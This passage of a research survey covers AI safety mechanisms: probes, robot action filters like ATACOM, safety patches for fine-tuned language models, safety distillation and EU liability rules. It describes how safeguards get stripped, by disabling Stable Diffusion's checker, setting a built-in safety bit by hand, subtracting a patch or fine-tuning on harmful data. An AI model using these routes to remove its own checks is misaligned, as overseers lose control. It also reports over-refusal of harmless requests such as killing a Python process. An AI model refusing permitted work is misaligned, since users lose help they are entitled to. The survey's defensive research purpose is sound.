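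Whoever runs the main model controls access to its activations. Anthropic and Google can attach probes to Claude and Gemini, and a company that uses those models through an API can't remove them. The company also can't add its own probes, because it receives only text. It can still check the model's inputs and outputs with a guard model of its choice.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose whether to add a probe to it. ShieldHead and the classifiers by Krishna and colleagues don't alter the main model. This makes them convenient to update, but it also means that the model still works fully after someone deletes them.

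Users may be able to disable a safety check that a component supplier ships with open weights. Stable Diffusion's public release included an image checker that compares the finished picture's CLIP vector with stored vectors for unwanted concepts and replaces the picture if they are too similar. People who run the generator on their own computers can turn the checker off with one setting.

In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) object to external probes for this reason and build the check into the model. They insert a block halfway through Llama-3.2-1B that reduces the safety judgement to a single bit, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. They then train the later layers so that the model helps when the bit is 1 and refuses when it is 0, which means the model does not stay frozen.

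On a benchmark designed to expose needless refusals, the new model refused 99.5 per cent of unsafe prompts, up from 42.0 per cent. But it answered only 32.8 per cent of the safe ones, down from 94.8 per cent, and refused questions such as how to kill (stop) a running Python process. Its accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 36.1 to 24.0 per cent. Feng and colleagues blame much of this on narrow training data.

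Someone who has the weights can also override a built-in check without deleting the block, by setting the bit to 1 by hand. With the bit set this way, the model refused only 39.0 per cent of unsafe prompts, slightly fewer than the original Llama model did.

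## Limiting a robot's actions after the model has chosen them

Probes and guard models learn from examples what to block. A robot's output can be checked more exactly because it is a short list of speeds, and a builder who knows the robot's dimensions can calculate where those speeds will take its arm. The builder can then specify a limit, such as a wall the hand must not reach, and correct any command that would break it.

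### From camera pictures to motor commands

A robot foundation model is a large pretrained model that moves a robot in response to camera images and a written instruction. Many are vision-language-action models, which developers make by training a vision-language model further on recordings of robots at work. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. RT-2 outputs each movement as a series of tokens, as a chatbot does with words. π0 keeps the vision-language model and adds a second network, the action expert, which outputs the movement as continuous numbers.

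Suppose somebody tells a robot arm to "grab the strawberry and put it into the box". π0 receives the instruction, the current camera pictures and the angles of the arm's joints, and outputs a target speed for each joint. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, ran π0 at 15 commands per second and put a safety layer called ATACOM between it and the motors. The layer computes

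a_safe = a_drift + a_err + B a_model

where a_model is the model's command. The matrix B reshapes the command so that it cannot carry the arm across a limit. The drift term allows for movement that the command doesn't cause, such as an approaching obstacle, and the error term pushes the arm back if it has crossed a limit anyway. ATACOM recalculates all this 60 times a second, because the arm keeps moving between one command and the next.

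### A hand approaching a wall

Suppose a robot's hand moves along a line and must not pass the 50-centimetre mark. The hand is at position x, and the model proposes moving it towards the mark at 20 centimetres per second. Let μ be the distance left, so x + μ = 50. Because this sum is constant, x can grow only as fast as μ shrinks.

ATACOM lets μ change only at the rate α(μ) v, where v is an extra control that the layer sets itself and α is a function that is 0 at the limit and grows with distance. The hand's speed u must then satisfy u + α(μ) v = 0. The pairs (u, v) that do so lie along the direction (α, −1), and the model's command determines how far to go in that direction. After scaling the direction to length 1, the hand's speed is

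u_safe = u_model × α / √(1 + α²)

For the Franka arm, Tölle and colleagues set α(μ) = e^(10μ) − 1, with μ in metres. When the hand is 10 centimetres from the limit, α is 1.72 and the layer multiplies the hand's speed by 0.86.

The table also shows a control barrier function, a widely used alternative that makes the smallest change needed to satisfy a safety rule. Here, the rule is that the hand may approach the limit no faster than ten times the remaining distance per second. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this setting in a safety layer called AEGIS.

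| Distance left | Proposed speed | Speed after ATACOM | Speed after barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 20 cm/s | 20.0 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 20 cm/s | 17.3 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 20 cm/s | 10.9 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 20 cm/s | 2.1 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| 0 cm | 20 cm/s | 0 cm/s | 0 cm/s |

ATACOM slows the hand earlier than the barrier function does. In this simple case, it also slows a retreat from the wall, because its formula scales the command in both directions. The barrier function does not slow a retreat.

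### What happened on the two arms

A real arm needs many limits at once. On the Franka, Tölle and colleagues covered the arm with imaginary spheres and required each one to stay inside the workspace and outside the box drawn around each obstacle. They also constrained each joint to stay within its range. They had fine-tuned π0 on about 300 demonstrations in which a person safely steered the arm to pick things up and put them in a box.

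The demonstrations didn't make π0 safe. It often hit the table when picking up fruit and knocked over obstacles in the two harder tasks, whereas every run with the layer stayed within the constraints. Success rates were similar on average with and without the layer. The layer raised them in the fruit task, because the arm gripped better when it didn't hit the table, and lowered them somewhat in the other two, most clearly when there were up to three obstacles. Successful runs with the layer took 24 seconds instead of 26 in the fruit task, 30 instead of 23 in the task with a ball next to a large cardboard box, and 22 with or without it in the hardest task.

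The air-hockey task is faster and leaves less room for error. A Kuka arm has to hit a puck into a goal while holding its mallet at the height of the table. Fourteen constraints require the mallet to stay within the table's bounds, the wrist and elbow to stay above the table, and the seven joints to stay within their ranges. Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned another robot model, Octo, on 500 simulated demonstrations and tested it at several stages of training, with 500 attempts at each stage. Octo alone broke the constraints at every stage, but with ATACOM it complied throughout and scored about as often.

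This is good evidence that the layer keeps working after the model is adapted, which few of the encoder and backbone edits in image generators did. Fine-tuning changed Octo's commands, but the limits and the arm stayed the same, so the layer needed no repair. The evidence from the real Kuka is weaker because the team considered Octo too dangerous to run there without the layer, so they had no unprotected run for comparison.

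### When the guarantee holds

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* that ATACOM keeps a robot within its limits under certain conditions. The builder needs a correct model of how commands move the robot, and must know where the robot and the obstacles are. Each limit has to be a smooth formula that ATACOM can evaluate. The motors must also be able to carry out some command that satisfies all the limits, which may be impossible if a heavy door is closing on the arm.

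Small errors in the robot model weaken the guarantee but don't void it. In the wall example, suppose an unexpected force moves the hand towards the wall at up to 2 centimetres per second, and the error term pushes back at 4 centimetres per second for each centimetre of overshoot. The hand can overshoot the limit by at most half a centimetre, so a builder could set the limit half a centimetre in front of the wall.

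Collisions with a table fit these conditions well because the table doesn't move and its surface is easy to describe. Collisions with objects on the table are harder to handle. Tölle and colleagues drew the obstacle boxes themselves to make them reliable, so their perfect record is evidence about the layer, but not about a robot's ability to find obstacles on its own.

AEGIS detects obstacles itself. A vision-language model identifies the most dangerous object, a detector locates it, and depth cameras measure its shape. Hu and colleagues prove a mathematical guarantee for the layer that holds if all of this is accurate. In 1,600 simulated runs, the layer raised the share without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent and task success from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent. Nearly a third of the runs still ended in a collision despite the guarantee, mainly because the system chose the wrong obstacle,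 misplaced it or underestimated its size. The layer also protected only the hand, so the rest of the arm could still hit things.

To avoid obstacles, AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm to heights that were rare in the model's training data. The model then behaved erratically and failed to finish the task.

Handing a patient the wrong medicine fails the conditions altogether. Suppose a care robot can pick up either of two boxes of tablets that are the same size, one of which is dangerous for the patient. If the boxes swap places, a movement that was safe becomes dangerous, though its positions and speeds stay the same. A layer that receives only those numbers must allow the movement in both cases or stop it in both. Applying a rule such as "never hand over a drug that isn't on the prescription" requires reading a label and a medical record, which a formula about distances can't do.

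### The case for several guardrails

Kim and colleagues use cases like this to argue that robots need several separate guardrails. They divide safety into three kinds:

- Action safety means staying within physical limits, such as avoiding collisions and respecting the range of each joint.
- Decision safety means choosing something sensible to do. A robot that gently places a soft toy on a hot stove has broken no physical limit.
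- Human-centred safety means behaving in ways that people find predictable and can trust.

The proposed design has a decision gate and an action gate. The decision gate checks the robot's plan and can reject it or ask the user a question, so it would handle a plan involving the wrong medicine. The action gate corrects the motor commands, and ATACOM could serve this purpose. Neither gate should share weights or training with the robot model, and every command should have to pass through both gates before reaching the motors.

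Some decisions, though not the one about the tablets, can be translated into limits on movement. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A decision gate working alone might reject the plan and leave the robot motionless, still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues would instead have the system widen the zone around the child from 0.3 to 1 metre because the pan is hot, and let the action gate steer the robot around it.

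Kim and colleagues argue convincingly that a collision filter can't judge plans. Their claim that the proposed design would close the gap is less convincing, since they support it with scenarios, not experiments. The decision gate would probably be another foundation model, with no stronger guarantee than the learned filters that chatbots use. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a gate may respond too slowly, and that it may share training data with the robot model and so make the same mistakes.

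### Training safety into the robot model

The main alternative is to train the robot model to behave safely in the first place. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this in simulated homes with deliberately placed hazards, such as fragile objects, narrow corners and a knife balanced on the edge of a table. Each violation adds 1 to a cost. Training then maximises

J_reward − λ J_cost

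where J_reward is the average reward for doing the task and J_cost is the average cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above a chosen budget and falls when it is below. The table compares the result with FLaRe, which trains for task success alone.

| Task | Success: FLaRe | Success: SafeVLA | Cost: FLaRe | Cost: SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
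| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

The total penalty for unsafe behaviour fell by 84 per cent, and success rose slightly in every task. The robot also stayed cautious on impossible tasks, where its average penalty was 2.20, against 71.68 for FLaRe. This caution depended on training with hazards. A version trained in simple rooms without them had a penalty of 5.01 when finding objects, nearly three times that of the version trained with them.

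SafeVLA has an advantage over ATACOM because developers don't have to write a smooth formula for each harm. The simulator only has to detect a violation when it happens, so in principle a developer could penalise handing over the wrong medicine, although SafeVLA's tests included nothing like that.

The drawback is that the budget limits only the average safety cost across runs. If 99 runs have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 200, the average is 2, which is within the budget of about 2.3 for finding objects. In practice, SafeVLA's worst run had a thirty-fifth of the cost of FLaRe's, but nothing in the training rules out a disastrous run. To address this, Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If so, they train the robot only on its task; otherwise, they train it only on getting back to safety.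 Compared with SafeVLA, this cut the safety cost by an average of 57 per cent and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. Because the second network can be wrong, they report test results but claim no guarantee.

*SafeDojo* (2026) compares training and filtering on the same robot model. Its method trains the model inside a video simulator that predicts the outcome of each movement. With obstacles near the target, the trained model completed tasks without a collision more often than AEGIS or SafeVLA, and beat the best of six alternatives by 8.25 percentage points. With obstacles in positions it hadn't trained on, it was only about level with the best method that trains without such a simulator. Training therefore seems at least as good as a filter when the filter has to find obstacles by itself and the room resembles the training data. A builder who can measure the obstacles in advance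 has a stronger reason to use a filter, and can also add one to a safety-trained model.

### New models, new robots and new rooms

A safety layer of this kind receives a command and the robot's position, regardless of which model produced the command. Hu and colleagues attached AEGIS to the model π0.5, and the SafeDojo team later attached it to OpenVLA-OFT on the same type of simulated arm. A probe would have needed retraining for the second model. With a safety layer, the builder only has to check that the new model's commands are in the form the layer expects and convert them if not, as Tölle and colleagues did when they turned Octo's mallet speeds into joint speeds.

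Changing the robot takes more work. The Franka's constraints would not work on the Kuka, because a different arm has different lengths and joint ranges and so needs a new model of its motion and new spheres. If the same Franka moves to another room, its joint limits still apply, but somebody has to redefine the workspace and the obstacles. Tölle and colleagues suggest that language models might eventually write these constraints, and they regard finding a notion of safety that carries over between robots and rooms as an open research question.

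SafeVLA can be reused in nearly the opposite way from a filter. Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 simulated interiors for training, and the trained model committed few safety violations in types of building it had never encountered, but the training has to be repeated for each new robot model. The supplier of a robot model could do that training once for all its customers, but it couldn't supply the constraints for a filter because it doesn't know where each customer's table is.

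## One safety patch for many fine-tuned language models

Suppliers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests before publishing them, but they can't control what other people then do to the weights. Models made by fine-tuning or merging a published base model are called derivatives. Han and Takahashi (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026) counted 845 fine-tuned versions and 617 adapters of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on Hugging Face in January 2026.

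A builder who needs a chatbot that can operate other software may find a suitable existing derivative, but probably won't learn how its maker trained it. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small base models and used a language model to read the descriptions that mentioned training or safety. It found a documented training dataset for 362 derivatives and a stated safety aim or measure for 147.

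The builder could repeat safety training on the derivative, but that takes compute and expertise, and every further derivative would need the same training. A patch that works on all derivatives takes less of both, because somebody makes it only once, from the base model.

### How much safety fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful, much as it brings back erased concepts in image generators. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction-and-answer datasets, using versions without safety-related questions. They tested 150 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests the model carried out, with both models and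 both datasets.

The size of the rise was hard to measure precisely. After four passes over Dolly, Llama carried out from 73 to 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the random seed used in training. In another test, the same fine-tuned model refused to insult Asian students on one attempt and insulted them on the next. A single test run can therefore make one model look several percentage points safer than another by chance.

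Fraser and colleagues also replaced the answers in the two datasets with answers that Llama itself had written. Training on these did much less damage, so the harm seems to come from unfamiliar content or style in the data rather than from fine-tuning itself. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions released before instruction training. If the team used those, part of the rise may reflect models learning to follow instructions of any kind.

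In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning did not uniformly reduce safety. They fine-tuned four instruction-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations, using four methods that leave the original weights unchanged. Across the 235 models they analysed, the safety score fell by an average of 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA³ (which rescales some of the model's internal signals) tended to preserve or slightly improve safety. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning, which put trained vectors in front of the user's text, more often reduced it. Gemma was the only base model whose fine-tuned versions became significantly less safe on average. But in a smaller experiment with 96 models trained on coding tasks, safety fell significantly.

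LoRA's good result is the most relevant one for builders because almost all the adapters that Taraghi and colleagues found on Hugging Face use it (48,007 of 49,982). But the result doesn't hold for all training data. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) also applied LoRA to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model whose safety was most stable in the tests by Taraghi and colleagues. The original model gave harmful answers to 0.2 per cent of requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 1.7 per cent with mathematics problems, 40.4 per cent with everyday physical reasoning and 85.6 per cent with general instructions. A builder who knows the base model and the method but not the data can't tell which of these rates to expect.

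### From a direction to a patch

Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), Han and Takahashi's method, starts from the aligned base model, the version that its supplier has trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. For a small model, they run it on about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and record the activation vector at the last token before the answer. They then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length 1:

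v = (μ_harm − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harm − μ_benign‖

In the aligned model, harmful prompts lead to refusals, so pushing activations along v should make a refusal more likely. In the main version of the method, every layer has its own v, and the patch changes the two weight matrices through which that layer passes on its results. For a matrix W, the change is

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

where λ sets the strength, 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones. Here v is a single column and vᵀW a single row, so this is a LoRA adapter of the smallest possible size. Finding the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on one graphics card and involves no training.

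Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), and the base model's matrix outputs (1, 2) for some harmful prompt. The component of this output along v is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so with λ = 0.2 the patch adds 0.44 in that direction. Suppose also that fine-tuning has changed the matrix in a derivative model, which outputs (1, 1.5) for the same input. Its component along v is only 1.8. The patch is computed from the base model's matrix, so it still adds 0.44, which brings the derivative's component to 2.24, slightly above the unpatched base model's 2.2. When the base matrix's output is at right angles to v, the patch adds nothing, so it should have little effect on unrelated behaviour.

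This reasoning assumes that v still has the same role in the derivative. Han and Takahashi checked this by extracting a refusal direction from each derivative and comparing it with the base model's. Among the Llama derivatives, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, but it poorly predicted whether the patch would work. The derivative with the lowest similarity gained the most from the patch, while one at 0.98 got worse. The refusal directions of Llama and Qwen were almost at right angles to each other, which is consistent with making a separate patch for each family.

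### Results on the Llama derivatives

The audit covers 14 checkpoints from two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. Han and Takahashi used about 60 per cent of the prompts to find the directions and the rest to score the models. Each model gets four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The checkpoints aren't a random sample, because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented derivatives and deliberately included some whose makers had removed the refusals or trained on harmful data.

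The aligned Llama model scored 55.8 for safety, and the eight models counted as its derivatives scored 4.9 points lower on average. The patch raised their average by 8.5 points, to 59.3. Han and Takahashi describe this as recovering 173 per cent of the loss.

The loss is smaller than this comparison suggests, because one of the eight is the original Llama-3.2-1B from before instruction training. It scored 17.5 points below the aligned model, but it never received the safety training it is supposed to have lost. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Two more were probably trained from that original model. At the one layer measured, their weights differ from the aligned model's by 18.3 per cent, exactly as much as the original's do, while the other five differ by at most 3.8 per cent. Those five lost only 0.9 points on average. The patch therefore seems mostly to add refusals that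 the aligned model never had, and it also raised the aligned model's own safety score.

Its effect varied widely between derivatives. Averaged over the four scores, five of the eight improved by 1.1 to 6.5 points and three got worse by 1.1 to 2.0 points. One of the three that got worse was a model for assessing cyber threats.

The safety gain also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. Three language models each labelled every answer, and the majority decided. When Han and Takahashi used one judge at a time on a slightly smaller set of derivatives, safety rose by 12.1 points according to the largest judge and fell by 0.1 according to each of the other two. Across all the benchmarks, the three judges gave the same label only 22.4 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected if each had chosen between the two labels by coin toss. The largest judge may well be the most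 accurate, but the study has no human labels to confirm this. Han and Takahashi treat the size of the gains as indicative only.

### Over-refusal and larger models

The next table shows the average change in each score after patching. A negative number in the third column means the models refused more harmless requests.

| Derivatives of | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests answered | General ability | Average |
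|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The small Qwen derivatives refused too many harmless requests, which is not the problem the patch addresses. Their score for answering harmless requests had dropped from 46.4 to 26.3, while their average safety score was 0.7 points higher than the aligned model's. The patch made them refuse even more harmful requests and slightly worsened the over-refusal.

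The balance is less favourable for the larger models, which matter more to most builders. The patch left the 27-billion-parameter Qwen derivatives slightly worse off overall. General ability did not change in the smallest Llama models, but this is weak evidence that the patch is harmless, since the aligned model scored only 16.9 on the general ability tests to begin with.

Some of the over-refusal comes from Han and Takahashi's choice of harmless prompts. They took these from the tests of over-refusal and general ability, so subtracting the prompts' average may push the model away from answering such prompts. They also tried ordinary Alpaca instructions instead on two derivatives that had done badly. For Vikhr-Instruct, a Llama derivative, the change in harmless requests answered went from −4.8 to +1.2 points. For a Qwen derivative trained on harmful data, it went from −4.2 to +4.5, though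 the safety gain shrank from 4.6 to 1.6. This looks like a better method, but two models are too few to establish that it works in general.

Anyone can also misuse a published patch by subtracting the update instead of adding it, which makes the model refuse less. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to release their patches only after a misuse review. This probably offers limited protection, because people who have the aligned model can extract a similar direction themselves. The makers of some derivatives in the audit had already used such methods to remove refusals.

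### Two earlier patches

*Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) introduced SafetyLock, which also takes safety directions from the original model and reuses them in its fine-tuned versions. SafetyLock adds these directions to the activations each time the model runs, whereas SDA stores its change in the weights.

RESTA, from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), works on the weights but needs no direction. Its user first makes a deliberately unsafe copy of the aligned model by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. Subtracting the unsafe copy's weights from the aligned model's gives a safety vector δ, and the repaired derivative has the weights

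θ_new = θ_derivative + γ δ

If a weight is 0.8 in the aligned model and 0.5 in the unsafe copy, δ is 0.3. With γ = 0.5, RESTA adds 0.15 to that weight in every derivative. In the original tests on Llama 2, RESTA cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 33.57 to 12.17 per cent after parameter-efficient fine-tuning and from 22.16 to 4.34 per cent after full fine-tuning.

Han and Takahashi ran both methods on their eight small Llama models. The table again shows changes in points.

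| Patch | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests answered | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| SDA | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

SafetyLock made the models refuse far too often, at least at the one strength tested. SDA improved safety more than RESTA did, but RESTA matched its overall average and made the models refuse slightly fewer harmless requests. The comparison also favored SDA, because its directions came from other prompts in the same benchmarks, while RESTA and SafetyLock used their own data. SDA's practical advantage is its smaller size. It stores one column and one row for each matrix, while RESTA stores one number for every weight it changes.

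### A safety network for each derivative

HyperSafe instead makes a separate safety component for each derivative and leaves the derivative's weights unchanged. The component is a side network that, like the classifiers by Krishna and colleagues, reads the main model's activations. It triggers a refusal if the prompt looks harmful, and it adds 3 to 4 per cent to the model's parameter count.

Duan found that fine-tuning often breaks a probe trained on the original model, so a builder would normally have to train a new one. HyperSafe avoids this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 18 datasets and trained a side network for each resulting model. The hypernetwork learned to predict each side network's weights from a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuned model, its average activations at every layer on 50 prompts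 from its own field. For another model fine-tuned from the same base, the builder only has to collect the fingerprint and run the hypernetwork once.

Aliev and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on 12 datasets that the hypernetwork had not been trained on. The table shows averages for Llama-3-8B, and its last three columns give the rate of harmful answers to three sets of harmful requests. OneShot is a competing method that fine-tunes the derivative on a single safety example.

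| Method | Task accuracy | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 69.3% | 22.4% | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| With OneShot | 54.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| With HyperSafe | 68.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OneShot was nearly as safe but made some of the models much worse at their own tasks, with accuracy on science questions dropping from 86.6 to 18.8 per cent. On Qwen2-7B, HyperSafe cut average rates of harmful output from between 19 and 31 per cent to 0.1 per cent or less, and task accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

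These rates look far better than SDA's, but the tests were easier. The team made all the derivatives itself, with known data and mostly the same LoRA settings, while Han and Takahashi used models published by other people. The only measure of false alarms was accuracy on each model's own task. This leaves out harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are the most likely to trigger a needless refusal. Even so, accuracy on news classification fell from 94.1 to 90.6 per cent, which suggests some overblocking. The tests also included no attacks designed to get past the side network.

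HyperSafe takes much more work to set up than SDA, because each base model needs its own hypernetwork and a collection of fine-tuned models to train it on. Leaving out models trained to follow general instructions from this collection substantially increased harmful answers on every held-out dataset. A base model's supplier could do this work once for all builders, but each builder would still have to generate the side network and keep it attached.

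### Adding safety before the derivatives exist

A supplier could also try to publish a base model whose safety survives fine-tuning, so that derivatives need less repair. Safety pretraining attempts this by changing the text used in pretraining. To train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, its developers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages as safe explanations and turned the most unsafe ones into educational articles and dialogues that end in a refusal.

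*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. Both received the same later safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics. After the fine-tuning, the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests rose from 0.16 to 0.80 per cent for SafeLM and from 2.58 to 14.16 per cent for SmolLM2.

Two differences may explain why safety pretraining lasts longer than later safety training. Later safety training uses a small dataset and changes the weights only modestly, so new training can easily overwrite it. Aliev and colleagues also cite evidence that its effect depends heavily on the first few words of an answer. If a model has mainly learned to begin with "I can't help", a small change to that opening can lead it to write the harmful answer. Safety pretraining uses far more data and shapes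 the model's predictions throughout a text. Shang and colleagues found some support for this by measuring how likely each model was to produce particular harmful words when continuing a harmful text. Later safety training hardly changed those probabilities, while safety pretraining greatly reduced them.

But SafeLM is much less useful than SmolLM2, averaging 27.42 per cent on four tests of general ability compared with SmolLM2's 48.00 per cent. On a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 26.56 per cent, where guessing would score 25. Few builders would choose such a model, however safe it stayed, and few suppliers would want to repeat pretraining for every model they publish.

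Shang and colleagues therefore used SafeLM as a teacher for ordinary models, a process called distillation. The student writes its own answer to a safety prompt. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token, p, with the teacher's, q, and reduces the divergence

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.6 to a word that continues a harmful answer and 0.4 to one that turns towards a refusal, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75 with natural logarithms. It falls to 0 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The training also includes ordinary instructions and answers, so the student keeps its other abilities.

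| Model | Attack success before → after fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% → 0.80% | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training | 2.58% → 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2 taught by SafeLM on its own answers | 0.16% → 5.16% | 48.20% |
| SmolLM2 taught by SafeLM on SafeLM's answers | 0.31% → 15.47% | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2 taught by a model with ordinary safety training | 1.78% → 15.82% | 48.12% |

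All five models looked safe before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then raised the distilled student's attack success rate by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points after ordinary safety training, and the student lost none of its general ability. Both the teacher and the method mattered. When the student learned from SafeLM's answers, its safety was no more durable than with ordinary training, perhaps because those answers rarely contain the mistakes the student would make.

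The method also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 11.57 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with distillation and 18.74 per cent for one given ordinary safety training. For the 8-billion-parameter versions, the rates were 11.86 and 16.66 per cent. In a vision-language model whose image encoder stayed frozen, fine-tuning on science questions raised the rate from 0 to 8.82 per cent after distillation and from 0 to 33.26 per cent after ordinary safety training.

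Distillation offers little protection against people who want to remove a model's safety behaviour. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then measured how often the models gave harmful responses on a separate test. With 10 per cent harmful data, the rate was 51.0 per cent for the distilled student and 57.4 per cent for the model with ordinary safety training. With 20 per cent or more, the two models' rates were about equal. SafeLM itself had a rate of only 23.2 per cent with 20 per cent harmful data, so much of its resistance did not carry over to the student.

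Only one teacher was available for these experiments, and most of them used the same mathematics dataset for the later fine-tuning. It is still unknown whether the advantage would hold across the hundreds of ways people have adapted Llama-3.2-1B. Distilling a new base model also does not change derivatives of the old one, so their users would still need a patch or a side network.

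## Which supplier answers for a fault under European Union law

If a patch fails or fine-tuning undoes a safety measure, several companies may have contributed to any resulting injury. The two European Union laws that matter most in such cases are the AI Act, which sets out what companies in the supply chain must do and tell each other, and the new Product Liability Directive, which determines who must compensate the injured person. The laws define the companies' roles differently, so a company can have no duties under the AI Act and still be liable under the Directive.

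### An encoder that misses a collapsed lung

Suppose a supplier edits an image encoder to hide gore, by moving the vectors of injured bodies towards those of healthy ones, and then publishes the encoder for general use. Nobody notices that the edit also gives chest X-rays showing a small collapsed lung almost the same vectors as X-rays of healthy lungs.

A second firm fine-tunes the encoder on X-rays and sells the resulting model. A device maker buys the model, freezes it, trains a head on it and sells hospitals a program that detects collapsed lungs. The program misses a collapsed lung, the doctor relies on its output, and the patient suffers a lasting injury.

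### Whether an encoder is a general-purpose model

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Article 53 requires providers to document their models, keep the documentation up to date and make it available to companies that want to build the models into their own systems. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain these duties, which took effect on 2 August 2025.

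If the Act's rules for general-purpose models covered the encoder, the device maker might have learned about the gore edit and thought to test its effect on X-rays. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many kinds of system. Under the Commission's test for this, training must have taken more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single calculations such as an addition), and the model must be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text.

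A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token. Suppose the encoder has 2 billion parameters and trained on 40 billion pictures, each cut into 256 squares that serve as tokens. The total is

6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁹ × 256) ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

which just exceeds the threshold. For comparison, the Commission's eight reference models have 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. But the encoder fails the other part of the test however large it is, because it outputs vectors and generates nothing.

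The European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so the encoder's supplier is unlikely to face action, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission accepts that a model can fail the test and still count as general-purpose if it is exceptionally general, and an encoder like CLIP can sort pictures into almost any categories that somebody can name. The Act's recital 98 also counts models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, without mentioning generation. The argument against counting an encoder as general is that most of its uses need a head or a language model that somebody else adds.

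A supplier that publishes an encoder alone probably has no duty under Article 53 of the AI Act to describe its limitations to those who build products with it, even though the encoder may go into far more products than a larger model containing it. That could change if the supplier released the same encoder inside a vision-language model or an image generator, since the whole model would then generate text or pictures.

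### How much change makes a new provider

If the encoder did count as a general-purpose model, the fine-tuning firm would become the provider of its own version only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

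If the firm makes ten passes over 200,000 X-rays, it trains on 2 million pictures, which takes

6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁶ × 256) ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

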